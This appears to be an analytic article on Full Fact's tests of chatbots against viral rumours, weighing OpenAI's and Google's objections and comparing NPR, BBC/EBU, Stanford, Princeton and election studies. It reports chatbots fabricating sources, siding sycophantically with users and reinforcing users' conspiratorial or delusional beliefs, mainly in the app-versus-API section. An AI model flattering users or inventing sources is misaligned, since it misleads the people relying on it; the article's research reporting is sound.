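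A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. That would help explain why a single fact check can matter so much for an obscure rumour, and why it might make less difference once many pages have repeated the claim.

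NPR also reported that Wack and other researchers had found that a model may give much better answers once fact checks enter its training data. This appears to refer to *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a preprint that tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations, such as government campaigns to spread propaganda abroad. Of 2,268 answers, 81% correctly rejected the fabrication, 3% repeated it, and 16% left it unclear whether the story was true.

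The models rejected a story 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and 76% of the time when none had. They also tended to use the specific vocabulary of published corrections that had been available during their training, which suggests that they had learned from those corrections.

The gap between 93% and 76% may overstate the effect of the fact checks. Fact checkers tend to choose stories that have already spread widely, and journalists and governments are likely to have denied those stories too. Judging from the percentages, fact checkers had debunked only about 18 of the 63, so a few easy cases could have widened the gap noticeably. The matching vocabulary is better evidence that the fact checks themselves had an effect, though the researchers call that part of their analysis exploratory.

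If models learn from fact checks in this way, the second round of Full Fact's trial came too early to measure the benefit. An article that didn't change Grok's answer about the Iranian human chain within days could still help a later model reject the picture, even without web search.

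## The companies' objections: developer access and older models

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had not tested what most people use. OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously and was still working on factual accuracy, but that an API doesn't provide the typical ChatGPT experience. It also pointed to the links in the prompts, which may explain some of the errors about pictures. A Google spokesperson called the Gemini models "out-of-date" and said Full Fact had reached them through a channel for developers. Google also said it had retested the same claims on the Gemini website, where "they were consistently debunked". X did not respond to a request for comment about Grok, which had given the most wrong answers.

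Full Fact used APIs because it couldn't tell which version of a chatbot people were using in apps or online. Outsiders do have this problem. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, found that ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model is answering. But a tester can record an app's answers without knowing the model's name. If Full Fact had also typed its questions into the apps, it would have seen roughly what its readers were seeing. The API's real advantages are that it lets a tester choose the model, fix the settings and send many questions cheaply.

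### What the app adds

An app adds instructions, tools and rules about which model answers, and any of these can change the reply.

The instructions are hidden text that the company adds to the start of each conversation to tell the model how to behave. An API request normally contains only what the developer writes.

Search settings also differ. ChatGPT has web search built in, so it can look up a new rumour without the user doing anything. The *Release Notes* from SpaceXSI, the new name of Grok's developer xAI, list web search and a search of posts on X as tools for Grok's API. Developers have to switch these tools on.

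In an app, the company also decides which model answers. While GPT-5.5 was ChatGPT's default, the app could pass a hard question from the quick "Instant" model to the slower "Thinking" model. It also moved subscribers on two paid plans to a smaller model after they sent 160 messages in three hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Two people using the same app could therefore get answers from different models. Some of these models are not available to developers. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday chats and offered it only in ChatGPT.

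App users can upload a suspicious picture, and Gemini's app can check it for Google's watermark. An API may also accept pictures, but the tester has to attach the file.

Apps also personalise their answers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes replies that draw on a user's past chats, a feature the company began extending to free users on 9 June. This makes a typical ChatGPT experience hard to define, because someone who has spent weeks discussing a conspiracy theory with the app could get a different answer from a new user.

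Search and picture uploads should help with a rumour, while a switch to a smaller model could hurt.

### Comparisons of apps and APIs

In the broadest comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, a Stanford team (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They asked each question five times on the chatbot's website and five times through the closest matching API, sending each pair of requests within seconds of each other. The questions came from nine benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, common sense, general knowledge and social bias.

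All seven models scored higher through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest gap, which was about the same as the difference between its API score and GPT-5.3 Instant's.

Two of the nine benchmarks are especially relevant to rumours. On AA-Omniscience, which tests difficult factual questions, the average score was 49.9% through the API and 46.0% on the websites. The other measures sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to side with its user. It presents a personal dispute, then a version with the moral roles reversed, and checks whether the chatbot sides with the person telling the story both times. The chatbots avoided siding with both storytellers in 79.1% of cases through the API and 67.2% on the websites. An app may therefore be more likely than the API to agree with a user who already believes a false claim, though the benchmark doesn't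 test that directly.

Individual results varied a lot. On one common-sense test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on the website and 88.3% through the API, the reverse of the general pattern. The researchers added publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests. The answers became less consistent, much like those on the websites, but the gap in accuracy barely changed. The cause of the gap remains unknown, and the team couldn't confirm that each website was running the same model as the API.

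In this experiment, the researchers switched off web search, or told Gemini not to use it where they couldn't switch it off, and asked all their questions in plain text. The experiment therefore leaves out the features an app user would probably find most useful for checking a viral picture.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between app and API. The researchers, mostly at Princeton University, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in ChatGPT and half through the API. Another AI model played a trusting user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Two research assistants graded every reply for bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help. They scored the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances.

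| Model | Bad behaviour per turn, API | Bad behaviour per turn, app | Good behaviour per turn, API | Good behaviour per turn, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than in the app, so someone who tested only the API would have judged the app too harshly. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API, but that difference could be due to chance, because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and channel.

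Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with another project's August results for the same model names. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a difference in method caused GPT-5's reversal. The model name they used points to whatever version ChatGPT is running, so OpenAI had presumably updated the model. Similar changes could have affected GPT-5 and Grok 4 during Full Fact's five-month trial.

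Neither experiment let the chatbots search the web to check a news story. The shopping audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used search, but for questions about products. In September 2026 they put 117 real users' questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each in the app and three times each through the API. Their software typically sent the same question to the API within 0.2 seconds of the app's answer.

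Even so, the app and the API mostly cited different sources. Of all the websites that either version of ChatGPT cited for a question, only 12.0% on average appeared in both answers. For Gemini the figure was 14.8%. Part of this difference is ordinary variation, because asking the same app twice produced an overlap of only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. Those overlaps are still about twice as large as the ones between the app and the API.

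The apps and APIs also tended to cite different kinds of source. Gemini was 44 percentage points more likely to cite YouTube through the API than in the app, and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit. If that also happens with news, Gemini's API may rely more on sites where people repost rumours. However, the researchers didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and couldn't be sure that the ChatGPT app and API used the same model.

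OpenAI and Google are right that an API result may not hold for an app, but the apps could have done either better or worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the apps did slightly worse than the APIs when both used the same model without search.

The search settings probably matter more for Full Fact's trial than anything else on this list. In the audit of BBC news questions by Suzgun's team, turning search off cut accuracy by 31 to 46 points, roughly ten times the average gap that Wang and colleagues found between APIs and websites. If Full Fact left search off for some models, app users probably got much better answers than the trial suggests. If search was on throughout, OpenAI's objection is much weaker. Full Fact could show which was the case by publishing its settings.

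At least one of the errors reached ordinary users. Grok's replies to people on X placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, and so did its answer to Full Fact through the API.

### How old the models were

Four of the five models came out between June and August 2025, so they were at least about six months old when the trial began. The companies released many newer models before Full Fact published its results.

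| Company | Models tested, with release dates | Newer or current models, February to August 2026 | Later releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro (June 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash (May), 3.6 Flash (July), 3.7 Flash (August); 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September), Gemini 4 (October) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant (May), GPT-5.6 (by August) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) |
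| xAI | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Grok 4.20 (March), 4.3 (by May), 4.5 (July), 4.6 (August) | Grok 4.7 (September) |

Google's complaint is fair where it concerns the two Gemini 2.5 models. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app's menu already offered Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 December 2025, about two months before the trial. Full Fact itself quoted Google's claim that Gemini 3 Pro "significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on every major AI benchmark".

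The 2.5 models were still a normal choice for developers, though. In May 2026 Google listed both among its "latest stable models" for cloud customers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was officially a preview. In September Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had already been using them, but said it was not deprecating them. Services that developers built on these models may still be answering people's questions, so the errors matter even if Gemini's own app no longer makes them.

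The complaint doesn't apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released it on 19 February 2026 and added it to the Gemini app that month. Google's release notes for developers list no newer Pro model before Gemini 4 Argon in October. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave seven wrong answers in the first round and repeated two of them after Full Fact published its fact checks. Excluding the two 2.5 models would leave 39 of the 60 first-round wrong answers, covering 30 of the 33 claims.

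Google could have made a stronger argument by pointing out that the trial included no Flash model from the Gemini 3 generation. Gemini 3 Flash powered the app's "Fast" option in December, and Gemini 3.5 Flash became the app's default in May, according to maxrave.dev's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash as its new default model*. Full Fact tested an older Flash model and a newer Pro model, so it probably missed the one that most Gemini app users were getting.

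OpenAI had a better case than Google for objecting to the age of the model tested, although Full Fact doesn't report that OpenAI raised this in its reply. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so ordinary users couldn't choose it during most or all of the trial. By spring the default was GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May, Quartz (2026) reported. Full Fact could have kept up with these changes while still using the API, because OpenAI also offers ChatGPT's default model to developers as "chat-latest", according to Neowin.

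However, a newer model isn't always the company's strongest. In August OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users, who had no access to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder said smaller models like Luna generally make more errors. It is not known how Luna would have compared with GPT-5 on Full Fact's questions.

It isn't clear which Grok model Full Fact was testing by the end of the trial. xAI's *Migration Guides* explain that the company retired the original version of Grok 4 from its API on 15 May 2026 and automatically redirected requests for it to Grok 4.3. Developers didn't have to change anything, so Full Fact may not have noticed. Several of Grok's errors concern material from after that date, including the cost of living video, the Manchester lease and the Ryanair window. If Full Fact was requesting the retired version, Grok 4.3 made those errors. Oracle's *Use xAI Grok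 4.3 in OCI Generative AI* (2026) was still describing Grok 4.3 as xAI's latest reasoning model at the start of May.

Outdated models are a problem for almost any test of this kind. Google released four new Flash models between 19 May and 2 September 2026, so even a trial that began with the latest version would probably have covered an old one by the time the results were published. Testing continuously, publishing results quickly and naming the exact model behind each answer would help.

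### Google's retest

Google ran its own test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then Full Fact had published its articles, in some cases months earlier, and a chatbot with web search could find them. In the first round of the trial, the chatbots often had no correction to find. Google's retest therefore can't show what users of the Gemini website saw when the claims were new.

The second round of Full Fact's trial is a fairer comparison, because the fact checks were online then too. Gemini models gave four wrong answers in that round, so if the website did debunk every claim, it did better than the API. The website's newer models or search tools could explain the difference, or search engines may have had more time to index the articles. Whatever the reason, the result is good news for anyone who comes across one of these rumours months later.

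Google's brief statement leaves out the details needed to judge the result. Full Fact's article doesn't specify the model, the wording of the questions, how many times Google asked each one, or whether it supplied the pictures themselves or only links to posts.

"Debunked" may also be an easier standard than the one Full Fact used. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the rumour about Prince William before adding its false claim about King Charles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly called miscaptioned footage of a UAE market fire AI-generated, which would also have led users to doubt the false caption. Google could count both answers as debunking the original claims, while Full Fact listed both as major errors. Google could clear this up by publishing the answers.

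### A test that would settle the dispute

Full Fact could resolve most of this by putting the same fresh claims to the app and the API within the same hour, several times each, before it publishes anything. It could follow the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who started every app question in a new browser session with no chat history, sent the matching API request immediately, and left a couple of hours between repetitions. For rumours, it would be better to fit all the repetitions into one hour, since another outlet might publish a correction between them.

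The API requests should use the model closest to the app's current default, with web search switched on. The app and the API should receive the same picture or video file. The people marking the answers shouldn't know which came from the app. The test set should include some true claims.

Asking 40 claims five times through the app and five times through developer access would produce 400 answers per chatbot. At its 2025 rate of about 54 fact checks a month, Full Fact would come across that many claims in under a month. The app half is harder because OpenAI's terms forbid users to extract data from ChatGPT automatically. Staff could instead type in the questions themselves, which would mean 600 app questions for three chatbots. That is a lot of work but feasible, given that research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues pasted in 560 messages by hand.

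Full Fact could also put the same questions to an older model through the API. Comparing its answers with the current model's API answers would measure the effect of age, and comparing the current model's answers in the API and the app would measure the effect of everything the app adds. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than the current model, but the current model did equally well in the API and the app, Google would be right that the model's age mattered but wrong that using the API did.

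## How the results compare with other tests

Two days after Full Fact published its article, the American public broadcaster NPR reported that chatbots had done "surprisingly well" on questions about foreign propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard had run the test in mid-July 2026. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?"

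NewsGuard's staff put the 30 questions by hand to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which had access to the internet. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine in June, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed the Ukrainians. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

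### Debunked, muddled or failed

NPR judged every answer on three criteria: whether it opened with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise; whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point; and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it met all three. It called answers that met none complete failures, and the rest muddled.

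One of the false stories was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI answered that the claim came from a 2025 report in the French magazine Le Point, and described the supposed report. Le Point had never reported the story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had promoted a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Someone who stopped reading before then would have believed the story and thought a real magazine had reported it.

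Google told NPR that its products had performed well, but it disagreed with the method because many of the failed answers "provided useful context and links". It also called the questions "rare" and unlike normal use. The point about context is reasonable for muddled answers but weaker for the AI-written summaries above search results, because NPR found that these tend not to mix a false claim with helpful caveats. The questions probably are rare, which is a good reason not to apply the failure rate to ordinary searches, but researchers need such questions to test how chatbots handle propaganda.

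NPR also put the questions to four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. For this comparison, it counted an AI answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Both standards were generous, since a chatbot could pass by adding a late caveat and a page of results could pass with one sound link.

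Chatbots failed least often, search results failed more often, and the AI summaries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo failed most often. Google's AI Overview usually debunked the story, but Bing's summaries usually didn't. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its poor result is based on at most 14 answers.

Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can comment on where a claim comes from. When NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots can also find and summarise a debunking that exists only in another language.

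Bad sources still seem to cause errors. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or the hardest stories may have had few other sources.

### Why Full Fact and NPR can both be right

Full Fact's results may not be far from NPR's, though their conclusions sound like opposites. NPR published the number of questions and emphasised the successes, but about a quarter of the answers in its test fell short of debunking the story. Full Fact published a list of failures without the total number of questions, so the rate of major errors in its first round could have been anywhere from about 4% to 36%. The chatbots it tested may therefore have done better than those in NPR's test, worse, or about the same.

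Several differences probably made NPR's test easier. NPR asked about events, which a chatbot could look up in written reports, whereas 54 of the 60 first-round wrong answers in Full Fact's trial were about pictures or video. The other six were about statements, events and documents, so the trial gives little reason to doubt that chatbots handle written rumours fairly well.

The stories in NPR's test had also been around for longer. Some dated from December, seven months before the test, and NewsGuard had fact-checked every one. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard explains that models start citing debunkings and reliable reports as these appear, so its regular audits use claims spreading that month. Full Fact asked its first-round questions even earlier, just before it published its own correction.

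NPR tested the chatbots that the public uses, so OpenAI's and Google's complaint about developer access wouldn't apply. But half of NPR's questions contained a false premise, which should have made its test harder than Full Fact's neutrally worded one.

A study of American elections also suggests that chatbots are good at rejecting familiar falsehoods. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 50 leading questions in English to each of six models. The questions covered recurring claims in ten states, such as fraud with postal ballots and voting by people who aren't citizens. All six models refuted the claims at high rates, and none affirmed them in more than two of its 50 answers (4%). Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were the most evasive, giving unclear answers to 22% and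 18% of the questions.

An AI model scored those answers, and analysts checked only a 5% sample. But the results are too lopsided for a few scoring mistakes to matter much. Officials and journalists have been answering claims like these for years, so a chatbot with web search can find plenty about them, though it may find nothing about a picture from that morning.

### What counts as a problem

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reported a much worse figure in October 2025, finding at least one significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists more than 3,000 answers, from June and July 2025.

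The percentage of answers with problems depends heavily on which problems one counts. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post about the study, reports that about 81% of answers had a problem of some sort, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Without Gemini, the average would have been much lower, at about 34%. Most of Gemini's problems were with sources. It credited the wrong source or gave none in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three chatbots.

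An answer can be accurate without citing a source. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between how a model cited sources and how accurate it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the second most accurate of their six models. Poor sourcing is still a serious fault in an answer about a rumour, because the user can't easily check the answer.

Some of the other problems were factual errors. Perplexity claimed that surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic, but Czech law doesn't regulate it. The chatbots also had trouble keeping up with new European leaders and the new pope.

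BBC/EBU noted improvements since an earlier BBC study, though the two studies differ too much for their overall results to be compared directly. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the answers behind it were about a year old, so the figure is a poor guide to the chatbots people were using during Full Fact's trial.

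The gap between definitions was even wider in a 2026 study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half failed without any factual error that Forum AI identified.

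Across all topics, about 30% of answers had at least one factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. Forum AI scored the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of human experts 86% of the time.

The table compares these tests with Full Fact's trial. The row for de la Fuente and colleagues covers their ordinary English-language questions about how to vote, not the leading questions described above.

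| Test | What the testers asked | Products | How they scored answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's trial, first round | An unknown number of questions about new, mostly false claims, many of them visual | Five models through APIs | Staff decided which errors were "major" | 60 wrong answers, total unknown |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions about 15 false stories | Six public chatbots | Opening, analysis and conclusion, ignoring side details | About 75% debunked the story |
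| BBC/EBU | News questions in 14 languages | Four public chatbots | Journalists rated accuracy, sources and other qualities | 45% had a significant problem, 20% a major accuracy problem |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 150 questions about voting in ten US states | Six models, five of them through APIs | Analysts compared answers with official information | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, 12% outdated or inaccurate |
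| Forum AI | More than 3,100 questions about the news | Four chatbots | AI judges trained to match experts | About 30% had a factual error |

Nobody should rank these percentages, because one answer could raise the failure rate in three of the tests and lower it in the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer about Prince William, for example, rejected the rumour but added a false claim with links to fake news articles. Full Fact listed it as a major error. Forum AI's judges should mark it as containing a factual error, and the BBC and EBU's journalists would probably have found significant problems with both its accuracy and its sources. NPR didn't check every sentence, so under its rules the answer would probably be a successful debunk.

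Comparing only the figures for factual errors doesn't solve the problem, because the tests also asked different questions. A chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly in NPR's test, but it would be useless to someone asking how to register to vote.

The difference between the BBC and EBU's 20% and the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found a year later also doesn't show that accuracy improved. Chatbots may well have improved, but only GPT and Gemini models appear in both studies, and the questions have little in common.

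The products can change during a test. In *AI and Elections*, a study of how ChatGPT and Google's AI answer voters' questions, States United reported that Google's AI began to replace written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026. The change seemed more pronounced for questions about elections. A list of links can't contain an invented deadline, so a switch like this could lower the error rate even if the model's written answers were no more accurate.

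### Facts that change or vary from place to place

The models that reliably rejected old claims about election fraud did worse on practical questions about voting. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 questions for each of the ten states, on subjects such as registration, identification and postal voting. They compiled complete answers from official sources, used an AI model to flag possible mistakes in the responses, and had seven analysts decide which were real.

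Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right on the main point but left out something, such as a required step, that could cause a voter to fail. Another 12%, or roughly 108 of 900, were outdated or inaccurate. Muse Spark twice dated the midterm elections 4 November 2026, a day late, and DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past elections in 20% of its answers.

Newer versions of two systems from Full Fact's trial did best. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models, including Grok 4.3, scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each question only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top two and the rest is large.

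This study also shows that a test through an API can use current models and clear search settings. The researchers chose each company's default model for free users, turned on web search and set the location to the relevant state. They still warned that apps may have extra instructions and safeguards. Meta didn't offer comparable access, so they typed the questions into its public chatbot.

The testers deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, pending court cases or a history of disputes, so the error rate for the whole country is probably lower than the one they found. But these states are useful for finding out where chatbots go wrong, because a page with last year's rules can look just as official as a current one.

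In Spanish, only 55% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. The models rejected false claims at about the same rate as in English. They seem mainly to have left out deadlines, exceptions and the steps needed to act on the answer. Their sources may be part of the reason. Stanford HAI pointed out that nine of the ten most-cited websites in the Stanford audit of BBC news questions were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services weren't.

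Full Fact found a similar pattern in Britain with its benchmark, whose first report came out in October 2026. The models answered many questions reliably, and on some of the more sensitive ones, none repeated the core misinformation. But some models presented old information as current or missed a change to a policy or figure.

Several models also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while many adults in England have to pay, though Full Fact may not have tested this question. An answer about prescription charges could be correct for a user in England but wrong for one in Wales, and neither would notice anything odd.

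The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British organisation, has also tested models on questions about public services. It found the models generally accurate, but some answers were significantly wrong. Some models buried useful information in long replies, and their accuracy fell when researchers made them answer briefly. An average score would not show the few bad answers, which matter most to people who rely on them to claim a benefit or meet a deadline.

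These results suggest that how well chatbots check facts depends on the task. They are good at rejecting well-known falsehoods but less dependable on rules that changed recently or apply only in Wales. Both tasks are quite different from identifying a new picture with a false caption.

### What the benchmark adds to the trial

Full Fact's staff scored answers to the benchmark's 22 questions, collected over ten weeks of daily testing, by hand. They used five criteria that Full Fact set out in the report:

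- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
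- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that Full Fact tested five models. Its headline is harsher than Full Fact's own account. Full Fact called the picture "mixed" and described a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

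The benchmark's separate criteria improve on the trial's single category of "major" errors because they let readers decide which faults matter to them. An answer could be accurate but lack a source, or be well sourced but out of date. Civic responsibility will be the hardest criterion to score, because two careful people are much more likely to disagree about whether an answer on asylum is balanced than about the current value of a payment.

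Daily repetition would help most with the trial's second round, where a single change of answer could have been chance. Suppose testers ask a model about a rumour every day for the ten days before a fact check appears and the ten days after. If the model is wrong nine times out of ten before the fact check and never wrong afterwards, the fact check or other new coverage probably explains the improvement. If it is wrong about half the time in both periods, the fact check probably had little effect.

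Full Fact couldn't delay an urgent correction for ten days to collect more wrong answers, so this would work only for less urgent claims.

Asking the same questions repeatedly shows a lot about how stable a model is on each question, but much less about how it would do on others. Five models answering 22 questions once a day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, but to only 22 questions. A model that always got one of them wrong and the rest right would have an error rate of 4.5%, and swapping that question for an easier one would reduce the rate to zero.

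The benchmark report's appendix fills several of the gaps that make the trial hard to interpret, because readers can check the wording of the 22 questions and dispute individual reference answers. But in later rounds, a chatbot with web search could find those reference answers, or a developer could improve its chatbot's answers to those questions without improving anything else.

Companies repair individual answers. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company, Google told NPR that it had already updated some responses, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes flagged answers "continuously". These repairs help users who ask the same questions, but they also make a better score on published questions weak evidence of a better model. Full Fact could keep some questions secret until it has finished using them, then publish them with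 the answers.

The biggest gap is images. A model could do well on voter ID and still place a fire from Glasgow in Tel Aviv.

A fixed list of questions also can't include rumours that start after it is written, so Full Fact would need a second, changing set of claims from its daily work, scored by the same published rules. That would keep the trial's most useful feature, its timing, and produce an error rate if Full Fact also published the correct answers.

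### Who should test the chatbots

Full Fact justifies the benchmark by saying that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework". Its report cites the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC there was broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors. These auditors would have access to the companies' systems and report to regulators, academics and others.

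The benchmark is more limited than an audit with inside access. Full Fact assesses answers from the outside, so it can start without a company's permission and publish results that the company dislikes. But it can't see which pages a model retrieved and rejected, or how many of a chatbot's real users received a wrong answer. An auditor with inside access could find out both. When Google retested Full Fact's claims, outsiders saw only the conclusion.

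Google's replies also show how difficult it is to satisfy a company with an outside test. Google objected that Full Fact had not used its public products. NPR and NewsGuard did use them, and Google objected to their questions and scoring. Both complaints have some merit. Google could answer them by publishing its own error rates for a sample of real questions, since it can collect one much more easily than Full Fact or NPR can.

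Independent testers have interests too. At a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news. One of its managers, Luis Jiménez, complained that the companies were "inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences". Public broadcasters have a reason to want people to come to them directly, just as Full Fact has a reason to want people to value fact checkers. Publishing the evidence is the best protection against bias from these interests. De la Fuente and colleagues offer researchers their full set of answers and scores, and NewsGuard has given outsiders new false stories and prompts so they can run their own tests.

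Many organisations have tested AI services, so Full Fact was a little too sweeping when it wrote in August that no independent public-interest mechanism systematically evaluates whether they are accurate, transparent and consistent. *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, a Computer Weekly article about the ODI's research, had already reported a call for "more independent benchmarks" and more public testing. But a benchmark that Full Fact runs for a year could track whether a chatbot is getting better, which is hard to do with the existing tests because most use different questions and rules.

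Full Fact can't make a company take part or correct anything. Its report names Prime Minister Andy Burnham among those calling for new global standards and principles for AI regulation. Standards could require companies to identify the model behind an answer or give accredited testers access to the version the public uses. Either requirement would have prevented much of the argument over the trial.

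Britain needs such rules more urgently if wrong answers leave people worse informed. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied British voters around the 2024 general election. Its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about one in eight turned to chatbots for answers, and that there was little evidence that chatbots made people less informed. The second International AI Safety Report raises more concern about individual mistakes. It reports that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they miss signs of an error or trust the system's judgement over their own.

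Both findings can be true, since a chatbot that answers most political questions correctly may leave its users better informed overall, even if they believe nearly all of its mistakes. This is less reassuring for people who use it mainly to check suspicious pictures, because a much larger share of those answers could be wrong.
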